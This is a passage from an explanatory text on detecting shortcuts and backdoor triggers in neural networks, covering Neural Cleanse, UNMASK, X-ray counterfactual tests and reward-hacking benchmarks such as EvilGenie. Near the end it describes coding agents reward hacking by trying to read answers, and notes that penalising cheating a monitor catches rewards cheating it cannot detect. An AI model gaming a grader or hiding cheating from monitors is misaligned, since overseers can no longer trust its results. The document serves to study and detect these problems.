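The method then compares the sizes for all the labels. It finds their median, then the median distance from that median, called the MAD. Each label's anomaly index is:

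|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The method flags a label as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median. For example, if the changes for five labels have sizes 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the median is 70 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. The label with size 20 has an index of 50/(1.4826 × 10), or about 3.4, so the method flags it. The label with size 60 has an index of 0.67, so the method doesn't flag it.

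Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six models with planted triggers and a clean version of each. The highest index was above 3 in every infected model and below 2 in every clean one. The method found the infected label each time, although it wrongly flagged 23 other labels in one face-recognition model and one other label in another.

But the researchers also found that detection became unreliable when triggers were large or affected many labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the method can't work with only two labels. Both sizes are then equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The method therefore can't be used on many of the tasks in which researchers have studied shortcuts, including the stars and moons.

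Qiu, Ma and colleagues also tried four larger networks on two datasets. Neural Cleanse distinguished the infected network from the clean one in one of the eight combinations. It flagged both networks in two others and neither in the other five.

An unusually small change doesn't prove an attack, either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 models that nobody had deliberately tampered with. Every one had at least one weakness that worked like a planted trigger. The main cause was the composition of the training data, which suggests that the models had learned accidental regularities. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of these weaknesses, while the researchers' more general methods found 315.

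Reese and colleagues report that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially for larger models. But natural weaknesses often caused false positives, which may be real discoveries for someone looking for shortcuts rather than an attacker.

A reconstructed trigger is more informative than a low description length because it suggests a specific feature to investigate. It also shows that the feature can change the network's answers, though not that it does so on ordinary inputs, where the feature may never occur.

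### Testing what the model relies on

A location rule and a very compact shape rule could have the same description length, so measuring that length can't tell them apart. An experiment can distinguish them by changing the location while keeping the shape the same.

The simplest test is to shuffle or remove the suspected feature and see whether the model's answers change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test for text classifiers. In the MNLI dataset, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. *UNMASK* notes that this correlation doesn't show whether a model trained on the data uses the word.

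Their system has a language model propose suspicious patterns, then keeps those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. After a further check that the classifier favours the label when the pattern is present, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing its meaning. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. For each pair of texts, the system calculates:

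p(suspected label | edited text) − p(suspected label | original text)

If the average is clearly negative, the classifier was using the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT, an early pretrained language model, used nine of ten patterns, but they confirmed only six for RoBERTa, a similar model. In sentiment data, they found patterns that predicted the label, but the model used none of them, and trying to remove its supposed dependence on them did not help.

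Editing an input can confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so a control is important. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested classifiers meant to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the X-ray's view in the training data, then generated versions of the test images with a different view. The stronger the correlation, the more often the classifiers changed their answers. Random alterations did not produce this pattern, so the classifiers were responding to the view rather than to any change in the image.

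Testing a network by removing one feature can miss a shortcut if the network can use another feature instead. A network that uses both location and size to identify stars might still do well after researchers shuffle the locations. They would have to shuffle both features at once to expose the shortcut.

Reversing the correlation is a stronger test than randomizing locations. Suppose a network classifies 80% of images by location and the rest by shape. With random locations, it gets 60% right. Another network might use only shape and also get 60% right because it makes more errors on unfamiliar layouts. If the stars and moons swap corners, the first network's accuracy falls to 20%, while the second's should stay near 60%. Accuracy far below chance is hard to explain unless the network is relying on the reversed feature.

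The wrong hints that Wang, Joshi and colleagues used have the same advantage over removing the hints, because a model that normally copies the hint might still solve the problem without one.

If researchers have found a circuit that seems to implement the shortcut, they can ablate it and repeat these tests. Ablation doesn't change the input, so an unnatural input edit can't explain the result. If accuracy on reversed examples rises while the network still performs the intended task, the circuit was probably responsible for the shortcut. Researchers can also ablate the same number of randomly chosen parts to see how much change to expect from damage alone.

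Removing neurons to test whether a network depends on them can mislead if too few are removed. *Neural Cleanse* found that the trigger still worked when only the 1% of neurons in one layer that responded most to it were kept. But disabling the trigger in a traffic-sign model required removing about 30% of the neurons in that layer, which lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Other neurons could evidently also make the trigger work, so someone who removed only the top 1% might have wrongly concluded that the network did not depend on them.

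A circuit found using an imperfect copy of the shortcut can also be incomplete. In one face-recognition model, removing 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Testing on newly collected data gives the strongest evidence about whether a model will work in practice, because it involves neither artificial edits nor damage to the network. It can also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. But the new data must not contain the same accidental pattern that the shortcut relies on. If another hospital also takes images of treated patients with their chest drains in place, a model that detects drains may do well there too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites research on COVID-19 models which found that testing on outside data was not enough to ensure reliability.

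A lower score on new data does not prove that the model took a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose or the scanner may be different. To find the cause, researchers need to compare cases with and without the suspected feature within the new data, or combine the new data with one of the other tests.

With coding agents, the nearest equivalent is to run the program on tests the agent has never seen. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, compared such hidden tests with human review, language-model judges and a check for edited test files. The language-model judges were very effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. A genuine attempt with a bug can also fail a hidden test, so somebody still has to look at how the program works.

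People may disagree about what counts as cheating. METR's staff saw agents write code to read answers that the agents wrongly believed were available. The agents could not have gained anything, but METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have taught the models to look for such answers.

### If training penalises simplicity

If a model is trained to avoid suspiciously simple solutions, the simplicity measure is no longer independent evidence about the result. The model can avoid a penalty for simplicity by learning the intended rule or by making the shortcut more complicated. Such training may still be sensible. Dagaev and colleagues did something similar when they gave less weight to images that a weak network classified easily, and their models became more robust.

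Suppose developers penalise simplicity in the 1,000 models from the first example until none of them fails the test. Of the 80 flagged models with a shortcut, 20 learn the intended rule and 60 keep the shortcut in a more complex form. Including the 20 that the test had missed, 80 models now have a shortcut, down from 100. But the probability that a model that passes the test has a shortcut rises from 2.5% to 8%.

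The 135 sound models that the test flagged must change too. For example, a network that had learned the compact rule for modular addition could avoid the penalty by going back to memorised answers, which don't help with new sums.

METR warns of a similar problem with penalising models whenever a monitor catches them cheating. This discourages some cheating but also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring code. A simplicity warning could likewise help people find an artifact and remove it from the data or the grader.
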